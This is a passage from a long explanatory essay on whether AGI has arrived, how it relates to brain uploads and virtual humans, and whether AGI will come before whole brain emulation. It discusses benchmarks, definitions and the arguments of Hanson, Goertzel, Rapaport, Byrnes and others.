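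Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, and acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had made the same comparison. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. Sol would probably also have done better with the extra features. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which Sol solved all six levels with those features, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

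The lower score is the right one for comparing models from different companies. The higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do in practice, because OpenAI's own programming interface can retain the model's reasoning in the same way. On the runs that Astra completed under both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) with the extra features, so the higher score was not simply the result of more computation.

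ARC Prize also found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. This is strong evidence that Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but games are a small part of what people do. Hendrycks and colleagues classify this kind of puzzle as on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already scored 7 out of 10. Full marks in that category would raise GPT-5's total only from 57 to 60. Astra has probably improved on GPT-5 in other abilities too, but in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed no score for any model newer than GPT-5.

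Many jobs also take much longer than a game. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the longest software tasks it completes at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. At 50% success, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. It warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer.

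The gap between those two horizons matters for the stricter definitions of AGI, because a programmer who finished only half of her two-day assignments would not be at the 90th percentile of her profession. The METR tasks also all involve software, so a long horizon is weak evidence of ability in law or teaching.

Research is harder to score, because part of the job is deciding what is worth doing and when a result is convincing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both of the agents' results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

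In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that a human had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Mathematics suits these systems better, because a computer can check a finished proof. In October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in a machine-checkable language, and warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

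### Whether AGI has already arrived

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI. They considered generality the key property, and these models could discuss almost any subject, work in several languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a new task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that generality is not enough if a model performs poorly, for example if it attempts any mathematics problem but often gets the answer wrong.

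Astra's results revived the dispute. On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called the model "a meaningful step change" and said it had effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC Prize said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". These statements are consistent because a model can match people on one benchmark without matching them in general. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors, also disputes that Astra is AGI.

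Those who think AGI has arrived can fairly complain that critics keep changing the test. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe AGI as a "constantly moving goalpost". Critics also have less to prove. Morris and colleagues hold that one can show a system is not AGI simply by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't, whereas showing that it is AGI means testing it on a very wide range of tasks. They add that the search for failures has to stop at some point, because failures that are rare and peculiar enough make no practical difference.

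Current systems do not seem to have reached human-level AGI. Almost any job requires remembering what happened last week and doing long pieces of work without supervision, so a system that still needs help with either lacks a commonly needed ability. Better memory tools may be closing the gap in memory, though, and most published memory scores are already a year old.

Part of the dispute is only about what "AGI" means. The paper *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists many rival definitions. One reserves the term for an AI that outperforms the smartest humans at every human cognitive skill. Morris and colleagues would call that a superintelligence, at Level 5. They put the chatbots that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig called AGI at Level 1. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues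 place at Level 4.

OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

AGI has existed for years by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard. No one has published evidence that AI meets the Forecasting Research Institute's standard in even a large share of occupations, let alone all of them. Competent AGI is harder to judge, because Astra may have reached it in many fields but no one has run a test broad enough to settle the matter. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a successor to the levels framework, argues that existing tests miss much of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. It lists the abilities that a broad enough test would have to cover.

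### Human data without a human original

Developers train these systems largely on text, pictures and speech that people produced, which helps explain why some can pass for human in a short conversation. But no developer has built one from a brain scan. Astra isn't supposed to match any particular person, so its mistakes can't be departures from an original, as those of a copy of Helen would be.

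Many of those mistakes are also unlike the ones people make. OpenAI says that Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. A person who could do that would not normally get stuck on a puzzle game because of a change in how her notes were stored. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, which in a person would suggest a brain injury. Morris and colleagues give the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew better than most people but sometimes gave hands the wrong number of fingers.

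This pattern is older than language models. In 2011 IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes how Watson then got a question about Chicago's airports wrong that any frequent flier in the United States could have answered.

A system may succeed at a task using a method most people would not use. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

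These are individual cases, and some failures do look human. Hendrycks and colleagues call a model's invented facts "confabulation", the word psychologists use when patients fill gaps in their memory without realising it. A model can also reproduce human prejudices and common misconceptions because it learned from text that contains them.

The differences still matter when measuring general ability. Adams and colleagues note that a person's skills in different fields tend to be somewhat correlated, so an examiner who sees a candidate solve hard calculus problems can reasonably assume that she will remember the exam tomorrow. The examiner can't safely assume this of a machine and has to test its memory as well.

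## Whether reaching one goal would deliver another

An upload of Helen Marsh would be easier to examine than a language model, because her abilities would go together as a person's usually do. This alone doesn't show that a successful upload would also be an AGI. Reaching any of the three goals might also deliver either of the other two, so there are six such claims to check.

| If engineers had... | would they also have... | Answer |
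|---|---|---|
| an upload | an AGI? | Yes, by definition, if one ordinary adult's abilities are enough. Otherwise no, though studying the upload would help |
| an AGI | an upload? | No, but it could help if enough information about the person survives |
| an upload | a virtual human? | No, because an upload is a copy of somebody, though much of the technology would carry over |
| a virtual human | an upload? | No, though a generic brain model would help |
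| an AGI | a virtual human? | Very nearly, for a character like Tom. No, for a model of a human brain |
| a virtual human | an AGI? | No, if he only has to chat. Yes, on some definitions, if he has to manage a whole working life |

### What the owner of an upload would have

Whether Helen's upload is an AGI depends on whose abilities set the human level. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, cites a colleague's remark that human intelligence covers a range and that an AGI only has to get within it. Helen is within that range, so by this standard a faithful copy of her is a human-level intelligence. The copy would still fall short of Level 2 in Morris and colleagues' scheme, as Helen does, and it might fail Hendrycks and colleagues' test because of the calculus questions.

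A company could upload a tax lawyer, a translator and a statistician, who together could do more jobs than any one of them. The team would not resolve the weaker Metaculus question, because developers can't meet its criteria by bundling separate systems. A single upload of a bright graduate who played video games might resolve it.

The company would then own minds that it did not know how to design. That problem came up in an exchange about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who described a future in which human-level AI first arrives through brain emulation. In Proulx's (2007) summary, researchers would scan human brains, run and study emulations of them, and use what they learned to build AGI that could improve itself.

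The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006) that even a perfect emulated copy of a person would not explain intelligence. Psychologists can already question and test billions of people, and one more inside a computer would not by itself give them the theory of intelligence they lack.

Goertzel replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*. He granted that emulating a brain would not in itself solve AGI. But he argued that researchers could pause, probe and alter an emulated brain, and would therefore soon learn from it how intelligence works.

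To learn how Helen chooses the fingering for a piece she has never seen, researchers could stop the copy just before she chose, save its state, silence one group of neurons and let it continue. Then they could restore the saved state and silence a different group. After a few thousand repetitions, they would know which cells her choice depended on. A living pianist remembers her last attempt, so she can never return to the same starting point. The method would also help with another of McDermott's worries, that even a very detailed picture of a brain would not show which details matter. Researchers could remove one kind of neuropeptide from the copy and check whether it still played the way Helen does.

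There is a small precedent in Shiu's fruit fly model, which suggested that the Ir94e neurons suppress feeding, as tests on living flies then confirmed. But that was one fact about taste, and language models give a reason to doubt that a full explanation would come soon. Their developers can read and change every number inside them, yet Rapaport describes the internal workings of most current AI systems as opaque. Even a complete list of the neurons behind Helen's fingering might not explain why that arrangement produces good choices. If Helen is conscious, she may also object to the experiments.

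McDermott was right that having an intelligent machine is different from knowing how to design one. For example, a company that wanted a version of Helen who could do tax returns might be able to add the skill directly if it understood how her brain worked. Otherwise it would have to teach her. Goertzel's prediction is still plausible if it means only that an emulation would speed up research.

### The argument that only an emulated brain would do

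Goertzel thought that AGI might also come from systems quite unlike a brain. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil calls reverse engineering the brain a critical source of knowledge but not the only way to reach "strong" AI, his term for AI that at least matches human intelligence.

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith disagree. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. The book is a second edition with the same core argument as the first, which Rapaport quotes at length. In simplified form, the argument is:

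1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. No mathematical model can predict the behaviour of a complex system reliably enough for engineers to use.
3. A software emulation of the brain would need such a model.
4. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
5. Therefore, nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence.

Complex systems, as Landgrebe and Smith use the term, can't be averaged over space and time without losing information, and their behaviour depends on more than the last step or two of their history. They count turbulence among the simplest examples, and say that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail because its results will drift exponentially away from reality.

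Rapaport asks whether premise 2 means that mathematicians don't currently know how to model complex systems or that no method of doing so can exist. The conclusion requires the second, stronger claim. Computer scientists have proved this kind of impossibility for the halting problem, showing that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith cite this proof to explain what they mean by impossibility, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their own argument.

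They rely instead on how large a breakthrough it would take. Smith says in a University at Buffalo press release, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), that it would need a mathematical revolution "of greater significance than the invention of the calculus". The book adds that leading physicists have ruled out such a revolution, and cites Feynman and Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either, and that the opinion of two great physicists is not a proof. In *Will AI Succeed?*, a draft for a debate book, he argues more generally that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is beyond computers, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. Without such a proof, it remains an open question whether AGI is possible.

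Premise 3 is also open to doubt. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon six weeks from now, because small errors grow, but it can still produce realistic weather. An emulation of Helen would likewise be poor at predicting what she will say next Thursday, but Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard requires only that it say something she might have said. The comparison assumes that the emulation's errors would not gradually push it outside her normal range of behavior, which nobody has shown for a human brain.

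For AGI, however, premise 4 matters most. Rapaport thinks that AGI needs results like the brain's, but that developers may get them another way. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who says that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder can be long enough, when a rocket would do. People also manage with incomplete models of the world, so he sees no reason a machine would need a perfect one. A self-driving car, for example, should have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but it doesn't have to avoid them all.

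Rapaport also notes that Landgrebe and Smith want an understanding of the mind at the level of individual human beings, not general types. He takes this to mean that an AGI would have to emulate one specific person perfectly. That standard is reasonable for Helen's upload, but AGI developers are not trying to meet it.

Part of the problem is that the word "emulation" is ambiguous. Landgrebe and Smith define it as one entity's imitation of another's behaviour, which could also describe a simulation. If premise 4 means only that the machine must behave as intelligently as a person, it is easy to accept, but premise 3 then fails because a machine can match behaviour without containing a model of the brain. If premise 4 means that the machine must reproduce the brain's workings, premise 3 is more plausible, but premise 4 needs its own argument.

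Landgrebe and Smith do try to supply one, by examining and rejecting rival strategies for building AGI. They have also denied that their case depends on perfection, saying that mathematics can't capture, at any level of exactness, even how a foraging parrot solves a new kind of problem on the first attempt. They say the new edition extends the argument to language models such as ChatGPT.

Some of what Landgrebe and Smith said about language now looks wrong. Rapaport quotes their claim that it is impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Judges in Jones and Bergen's study usually took GPT-4.5 for the human. Five minutes of small talk falls far short of handling any given conversation, but it does show that collecting the data can begin. Astra has since learned the rules of unfamiliar games, but it had to explore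 first, so Landgrebe and Smith could still say that it has not done what the parrot does.

If a machine can have human-level ability without emulating a brain, premise 4 is false. Landgrebe and Smith could still be right about complex systems, but their argument would count against emulations such as Helen's upload and not against AGI in general, including the accounting firm's office system.

### Rebuilding Helen with an AGI's help

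The office system, however capable, has no information about Helen, so an AGI alone is not enough to produce an upload of her. It could still do much of the work of making one. Given a good scan of her brain, it might correct the map and work out how each cell responds to its inputs, which is the problem Koene says the 2008 roadmap did not address. The result would still be a whole brain emulation, even though an AGI helped build it.

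A looser version of uploading does not require whole brain emulation. Suppose Helen dies and a technician ruins half her brain before anyone can scan it. Her family gives an AGI a scan of the other half, along with her letters, recordings, photographs and medical records, and asks it to build a mind that thinks as she did, using any method. If "uploading" only means ending up with a digital Helen, AGI could deliver it this way.

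An AGI might learn far more from the records than the makers of today's replicas do. It could compare a butcher's bill with a line in her sister's diary and work out what the family ate one Sunday in 1961. But no amount of intelligence can recover information that has left no trace. Suppose two women with different memories would both have left exactly the evidence that survives, including the partial scan. A method that works only from that evidence has to treat the two cases alike, so it can't be reliably right about both.

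The AGI can still make good guesses. If it fills in a thousand details of Helen's past, each with a 90% chance of being right, about a hundred will be false. Neither the family nor the copy will know which ones, and the copy may remember them as vividly as the rest.

A partial scan helps more if the missing parts are much the same in everyone. If all human neurons of a certain type carry the same receptors, the AGI can learn this from other brains and apply it to Helen's. It could also read her version of the COMT gene, which affects dopamine, from almost any cell in her body. A memory of her sister is harder to replace. The AGI might recover part of it if it was stored across both halves of the brain, but if it was stored only in the ruined half, the AGI would again have to guess from the letters.

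Even a correct guess may not be a memory. If the AGI correctly guesses that Helen's mother cooked lamb on Sundays because most families in her town did, the copy would have believed the same thing even if Helen had remembered fish. Lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame describe John Locke's theory of survival, in which a later being is me only if it has the right kinds of psychological connections to me. A lucky guess seems to be the wrong kind of connection. For the copy to be more than an imitation, the surviving information must depend on Helen's own mind closely enough that the copy would have remembered things differently if she had.

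A letter can meet that condition for a single fact, but this may not be enough. A biographer who reads Helen's letter about the lamb also has a belief that depends on her memory, yet he doesn't remember her mother's kitchen. To give the copy more than a biographer's knowledge, the AGI would have to recover how Helen experienced the memory, including the smells she associated with it and any resentment it still caused. It would also have to recover habits and skills she could never have put into words, such as how she placed her fingers to play a chord. Letters would preserve very little of this, but a scan could preserve much of it if neuroscientists are right that synapses store memories.

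The invented words that Helen learned in secret before her scan would help to show whether an AGI had recovered information from her brain or only imitated her. An AGI that had only her letters could not know the words. If a copy based on the partial scan knew them, the AGI must have recovered something from her brain, even if the copy ran on software quite unlike a brain. The copy would then be more than a behavioural replica but less than a whole brain emulation. Someone who accepts Locke's view might call it Helen with parts missing, while someone who thinks a person is a biological organism would not accept even a perfect copy as Helen.

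### Uploads and invented people

A games studio that could make uploads might try to save money on Tom, an invented barman, by uploading a real barman called Joe and changing his name. The customers would be happy, but he would still be Joe, with Joe's own past. To turn him into an invented person, engineers would have to give him a different past, which takes a better understanding of memory than copying does. Uploads could help more indirectly. Modellers could compare many of them to learn what human brains have in common, then build a generic one.

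Building a generic virtual human that talked and learned as people do would not produce an upload of anybody. In *How Can We Possibly Tell If It's Conscious?*, Kurzweil separates making a machine that convincingly passes for a human from the "more difficult task" of recreating a specific person. The generic model would give an uploading project tested models of each type of cell and a simulated body, but the wiring and memories would still have to come from the person being uploaded.

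Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) similarly distinguishes reverse engineering a generic human brain from duplicating that of the biologist PZ Myers. But it says a brain's design probably can't be fully separated from its experience, because a brain develops by interacting with its surroundings. Rapaport goes further and says that there is no generic brain, so an emulation would have to be of a particular person's brain. If they are right, the makers of an adult model would have to give it some sort of past. An invented childhood might make the model more like a real person, but the model would be a different person from Helen.

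### How long a virtual human has to keep it up

Human-level AGI could probably be used to create a convincing virtual human. A system that can learn any desk job should be able to learn to play a barman for a studio that already has software for the face and voice. To be convincing, it would have to hide most of what it knows and make occasional mistakes, such as giving the wrong change. But it would not give a neuroscientist a model of a human brain, because it need not work like one.

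Conversely, Tom would not have to be an AGI to pass for human in a short conversation, since the language models in Jones and Bergen's study did so mostly by making small talk.

Longer conversations are harder. Rapaport says that Landgrebe and Smith regard mastery of language as necessary and sufficient for AGI. By that standard, a virtual human who had mastered conversation would be an AGI even if he did nothing else. But they mean more than small talk. They expect machines to fail by, for example, missing a pun or answering an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport points out that people sometimes do both, so a fair test would compare Tom's mistakes with other people's.

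Tom would have to do much more over a forty-year working life. He would have to learn several new tills, calm down a customer he argued with last winter, work out which colleague was stealing, and train his replacement. If the pub closed, he would have to find another trade. The studio could not write all this into his persona, because nobody could know what would happen. Tom would have to learn from experience, remember what he learned for decades, and apply it to new situations. GPT-5, which scored zero for storing long-term memories, could not have done this without help.

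If Tom did all this as well as people do, he would fall within the human range that Rapaport's colleague describes and would be an AGI in that sense. If his makers gave him the abilities of a well-educated adult, he might also meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. He still wouldn't meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which no human could meet. So a complete virtual human is guaranteed to be an AGI only under definitions that a single person could meet.

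Virtual characters might also help researchers build an AGI, even if the characters were far from complete people. Proulx describes Goertzel's proposal to put talking parrots, each with its own knowledge and habits, into the online world Second Life. The parrots would have a built-in drive to use language correctly and would learn from conversations with thousands of human users. Goertzel suggested doing the same with humanoid figures such as a baby, which would lack a human infant's inborn biases but have far more teachers. The character's main purpose in this plan is to attract teachers, and whether it became an AGI would depend on how well its software could learn.

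## The argument that human-level AGI will come before exact brain emulation

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. He expected computers to become powerful enough to match the brain and scanners to become good enough to show engineers how it works. The engineers would then build machines that worked the same way.

In *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI*, Goertzel (2007) thought AGI would arrive well before brain scanning could produce it. He guessed that emulating the human brain would lead to AGI in about 2040, because neuroscientists did not yet understand higher-level thought at all. He thought computer scientists might build AGI by 2020 if someone funded a concerted effort, and that his own Novamente project might even do it in five years, with enough money and if everything went right.

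Goertzel also thought that designing a mind was faster but less predictable than copying the brain. Designers don't have to wait for neuroscientists, but they may not be clever enough, or may choose designs that fail. If researchers instead map what the brain does and reproduce it in a machine, he argued, they are bound to get an AI eventually.

AGI did not arrive by 2012, when Novamente's five-year timeline ended, or by 2020. The 2020 date was not a clean test, because Goertzel had made it conditional on funding that he said did not yet exist. Investors eventually put enormous sums into AI, but mostly into large neural networks rather than systems like Novamente. His prediction that AGI would come before exact brain emulation has held up better than his dates, since AI models can now learn the rules of unfamiliar games and nobody has emulated a worm.

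His 2040 date was for emulating the brain, by which he meant learning how it works and reproducing those processes, not necessarily in detail. That is closer to neuromorphic AGI than to uploading. An exact copy of Helen Marsh would presumably take longer.

### Five premises

The case for AGI coming first combines points that different writers have made:

1. Many different designs could reach human-level AGI, but an exact emulation has to match one particular brain.
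2. Emulation has to wait for slow physical work, such as scanning brains and tracing their wiring.
3. Before anyone knows enough about the brain to finish an emulation, someone will know enough to build neuromorphic AGI.
4. Human-level ability may take less computing power than emulating a brain.
5. AI attracts far more money and talent than emulation does.
6. Therefore, human-level AGI will probably come before exact emulation.

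Each premise supports the conclusion separately, so the conclusion could still hold if one or two of them failed. The third premise concerns what brain research itself would produce, so it would still favour AGI if ordinary AI research stalled. In the conclusion, "AGI" means an AGI that is not an emulation.

### One target or many

An accounting firm can use an office system of any design that does the job. AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* compares the situation to flight. Someone in 1900 might have wondered whether the first flying machine would flap its wings like a bird, but the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had fixed wings, a much simpler design. Helen's emulators can't choose a simpler design, because even a very intelligent system fails if it departs from her brain.

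But we can't infer much about how hard a task is from the number of results that would count as success. Very few people can write a great novel, even though countless great novels are possible, whereas anyone with a photocopier can copy *Middlemarch*, which has only one correct text. Designing a mind may likewise be harder than copying one. Someone copying a brain also knows that the original works.

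Early brain copies will probably contain mistakes, though, and some of them would rule out an exact emulation without ruling out an AGI. Suppose a poor scan leaves Helen's copy with no memory of her childhood or her sister, but the copy can still learn any ordinary job. It is an AGI by the standard of one ordinary adult. Nick Bostrom, Sandberg's co-author on the 2008 roadmap, allowed for such results in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought a low-fidelity copy might be humanlike without being a copy of anyone in particular, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide.

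In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson was less hopeful about copies that were nearly right. He expected most models that got an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotions, to go mad or attempt suicide. A failed copy of Helen might therefore be neither Helen nor useful to an employer. So the first premise is true, but it gives the argument little support until we know how hard copying is.

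### Slow physical steps

AI developers can test many ideas by changing a program and running it, whereas emulation researchers have to handle brain tissue. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), an online analysis whose author worked with the language model Claude Opus 4.6, estimates how fast emulation could go if a superintelligent AI did everything except the physical work. Imaging a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers. With four times as many of each, imaging could take three months, but the chemical preparation would take several weeks however many people worked on it.

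Other steps have to come before the scan. Neurons grown in a dish for experiments need months to mature. Researchers would also want to emulate at least one mouse before destroying a human brain, because if they scanned Helen and then discovered they should have stained for another molecule, they could not scan her again. According to the analysis, the whole process would take about six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. These are rough calculations about an industry that doesn't exist, so it could easily take years.

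Eth (2017) argues in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that emulation also needs a new invention, because researchers must observe the chemistry inside living synapses on a large scale. Electron microscopes work only on dead tissue, MRI is too coarse, and electrodes that record single cells can follow only a few at a time. He concludes that emulation will probably require nanoscale neural probes, which could record throughout a living brain but did not exist when he wrote. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought that scans and laboratory experiments on neurons would be enough. Expansion microscopy has since strengthened their case a little, because it can show which receptors a synapse has, but it also works only on dead tissue.

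AI also depends on slow physical work, since developers need chip factories, power stations and data centres. But a large industry already builds those, while no industry builds brain scanners by the thousand. AI might speed up the laboratory work for brain emulation, which would shorten the delay. But an AI that could run the whole project would probably be an AGI already, so AGI would still have come first.

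### What brain research would produce first

Eth compares three routes to AGI. All of them need powerful computers, but they differ in what their builders have to find out.

| Route | What the builders have to find out | Where they would learn it |
|---|---|---|
| De novo AGI | Any algorithms that produce intelligence | AI research |
| Neuromorphic AGI | The main principles by which the brain processes information | Neuroscience |
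| Whole brain emulation | How the brain's parts behave in detail, and how one particular brain connects them | Neuroscience, brain scans and probably nanoscale probes |

Eth says that neuromorphic AGI takes more conceptual understanding than emulation but less knowledge of details. The builders of a neuromorphic AGI can also work around what they don't know. If neuroscientists can't discover how the brain stores names, the builders can give their machine an ordinary database. Helen's emulators can't do that, because Helen sometimes forgets her pupils' names and a copy with a database never would.

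Eth reports that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, considered neuromorphic AGI more dangerous than either de novo AGI or emulation. It would be messier than de novo AGI, so its builders would find it harder to give it the values they wanted, and unlike an emulation, it would not inherit human compassion. Since work on emulation also advances neuromorphic AGI, Bostrom suggested that promoting de novo AGI might be better, even if emulation would be safer. His worry depends on the assumption that people trying to copy a brain could easily build neuromorphic AGI first.

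Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, explains why that might happen in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023). He proposes that the cortex and several other parts of the brain run large-scale learning algorithms. A connectome of those parts would mostly record what one individual had learned, and would show only indirectly how the learning worked. The builders of a brain-like AGI need only the algorithm, because their machine can learn the rest for itself, while Helen's emulators also need everything her brain has learned. The AGI builders would therefore be ready first, and Byrnes expects that somebody would then build one.

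Byrnes thinks emulation might arrive at nearly the same time as brain-like AGI if researchers already had complete human connectomes when they worked out the algorithm. But he also gives reasons why it could still take years longer. Engineers might find that chips run the algorithm best in a format very different from the brain's, and converting Helen's memories to that format might damage them. The emulation might also need chemical data that the connectome lacks. And a brain that has spent a lifetime controlling one body may struggle to control another.

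*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* makes the stronger claim that partial brain emulations must come before whole ones and would help AI developers even if nobody understood how the emulations worked. While one team worked up from emulating mouse brains to emulating human ones, another could take the emulated mouse cortex, enlarge it many times over and train it like any other neural network.

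Partial success isn't always useful, however. A comment on the *Superintelligence* study guide compares emulation to stealing a technology instead of inventing it. If an advanced civilisation kept its machines in a locked building nearby, better lock-picking tools would get us nothing until we opened the lock, and then we would have all the machines. If emulation is like that, a half-finished one is worthless, and the first finished one could arrive before any neuromorphic AGI.

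*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* calls such a sudden leap implausible, because researchers learn about the brain gradually, one species, region or type of cell at a time. Gradual progress is a good reason to expect partial emulations, but it doesn't show that they would be intelligent. Shiu's fruit fly model, for example, is already a partial emulation, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone build AGI.

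Byrnes's distinction between an algorithm and what it has learned is a better reason to expect the useful knowledge to come first. But it depends on his theory of the cortex, which he presents as his own view. The third premise also assumes that people building an emulation need to understand how the brain learns, but some writers think they could copy the brain without that understanding.

### Copying without understanding

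Hanson's 1994 essay describes how uploads could come first. He supposes that designing an intelligent system from scratch is one of the hardest tasks people have ever faced, so computers would match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them to think. Meanwhile, neuroscientists would learn how small units of the brain behave, perhaps single cells or synapses. Engineers could then take a brain apart, model each unit and connect the models as the originals were connected.

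The result would have human-level intelligence, although nobody would understand how it worked above the lowest level. Hanson compares this to moving old software to a new computer. Programmers can do that without knowing how the software works, as long as they understand the language it was written in.

He later developed the idea into a book, *The Age of Em*, where "em" is short for emulation. In a blog post about the book, *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he wrote that "even if ems take many centuries, they will still come before" human-level AI built by the usual methods. He argued that those methods would take centuries at past rates of progress. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also put AI at least a century away. According to AISafety.info, in 2024 he still expected ems before other forms of cheap AGI.

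Recent AI has made Hanson's long timetable much harder to defend. Because he specified cheap AGI, an AGI that cost more than the workers it replaced would not prove him wrong. His claim about copying could still be right even if his timetable is wrong.

Franco Cortese makes a similar claim in the Lifeboat Foundation's *How Could WBE+AGI be Easier than AGI Alone?* Engineers normally have to understand a machine to build it, he writes, but the brain already exists, so they could reproduce it by modelling its smallest parts, without a theory of how those parts produce a mind. He calls this "blind replication" and accepts that engineers could not reliably modify the copy.

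Cortese also argues that creating an upload first could be the quickest way to get an AGI. He assumes that the upload would think about a million times faster than a person, because electronic signals travel that much faster than signals between neurons. By his figures, it would have 1,750 subjective years to design an AGI for every week that passed outside. But he confuses signal speed with the amount of computation. Running Helen a million times faster takes roughly a million times as many operations per second, so a computer that can barely run her at normal speed can't speed her up.

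### The cells still have to be understood

Hanson's comparison requires that the programmers understand the language. For a brain, that means knowing how each kind of cell behaves, as Hanson accepts in a talk on *The Age of Em*. Cortese concedes that neurobiologists may not yet know enough.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, thought brain emulation would take a long time. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises his view that knowledge of how the brain's parts behave is not growing exponentially. Allen was just as doubtful that anyone would soon design a human-level AI from scratch, so his argument is a reason to expect both later, but not to expect one before the other.

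Byrnes gives examples in *Examples informing my pessimism on uploading*. When a baby suckles, certain neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and release a pulse of oxytocin, the hormone that makes milk flow. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others apparently took decades to produce a model of the cells that explained the pulses. In their 2008 model, the cells release chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. These neurons were unusually easy to study, and the researchers knew what they were trying to reproduce. People copying a brain without understanding it would not know what the cells were supposed to do, so they could build a model that doesn't produce the pulses and think it was finished.

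A cell's response can also depend on what happened hours earlier. People who eat something and feel sick a few hours later often come to dislike that food. A 2015 study that Byrnes cites found two chemical processes in the brain that seem to make this possible. Both start 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One lasts until about three hours after the taste, and the other until about eight. A researcher who assumed that only the last few seconds mattered might be unable to make sense of the measurements.

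Blind copying saves work if the brain has only a few kinds of part arranged into many kinds of circuit, because researchers could then study the parts without working out what the circuits do. Byrnes suspects that the brain has about as many kinds of part as kinds of circuit. He estimates that there are at most a few thousand kinds of circuit, because only about 20,000 protein-coding genes specify the whole body. He also points to unusual parts, such as a synapse in the thalamus that joins three neurons instead of two. If he is right, studying every part could take as long as working out what the circuits do.

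Some researchers would avoid simulating brain cells altogether. In a comment on Byrnes's post, a participant in a workshop on emulation describes a plan to record everything a mouse senses and does, then train an artificial network to make a virtual mouse behave the same way. This would need little neuroscience, but the network would not reproduce the mechanisms of the mouse's brain. The same method would produce a very good behavioural replica of Helen.

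Modellers could also replace understanding with a huge number of measurements. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* considers experiments that each record how a neuron of a given type and state changes after certain inputs. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many they would need, but with enough measurements the copy might learn new piano pieces as Helen does, although nobody could explain why the rules worked.

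Hanson and Cortese are therefore right that copyists don't need a theory of mind. But copyists would still have to find out how Helen's cells behave and learn, and an AI company could use that knowledge to build AGI. It could apply the measured rules to a generic brain model wired from average data, then teach the model as one would teach a child. The company would not need Helen's memories or a theory of intelligence. Average wiring might not be good enough, and the teaching might take years, so the company might not finish first.

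### If AGI needs little from neuroscience

AI developers may reach AGI without any of this brain research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes so little to AI. If language models or their successors become human-level AGI, AGI will have come first, whether or not brain research would also have led to it.

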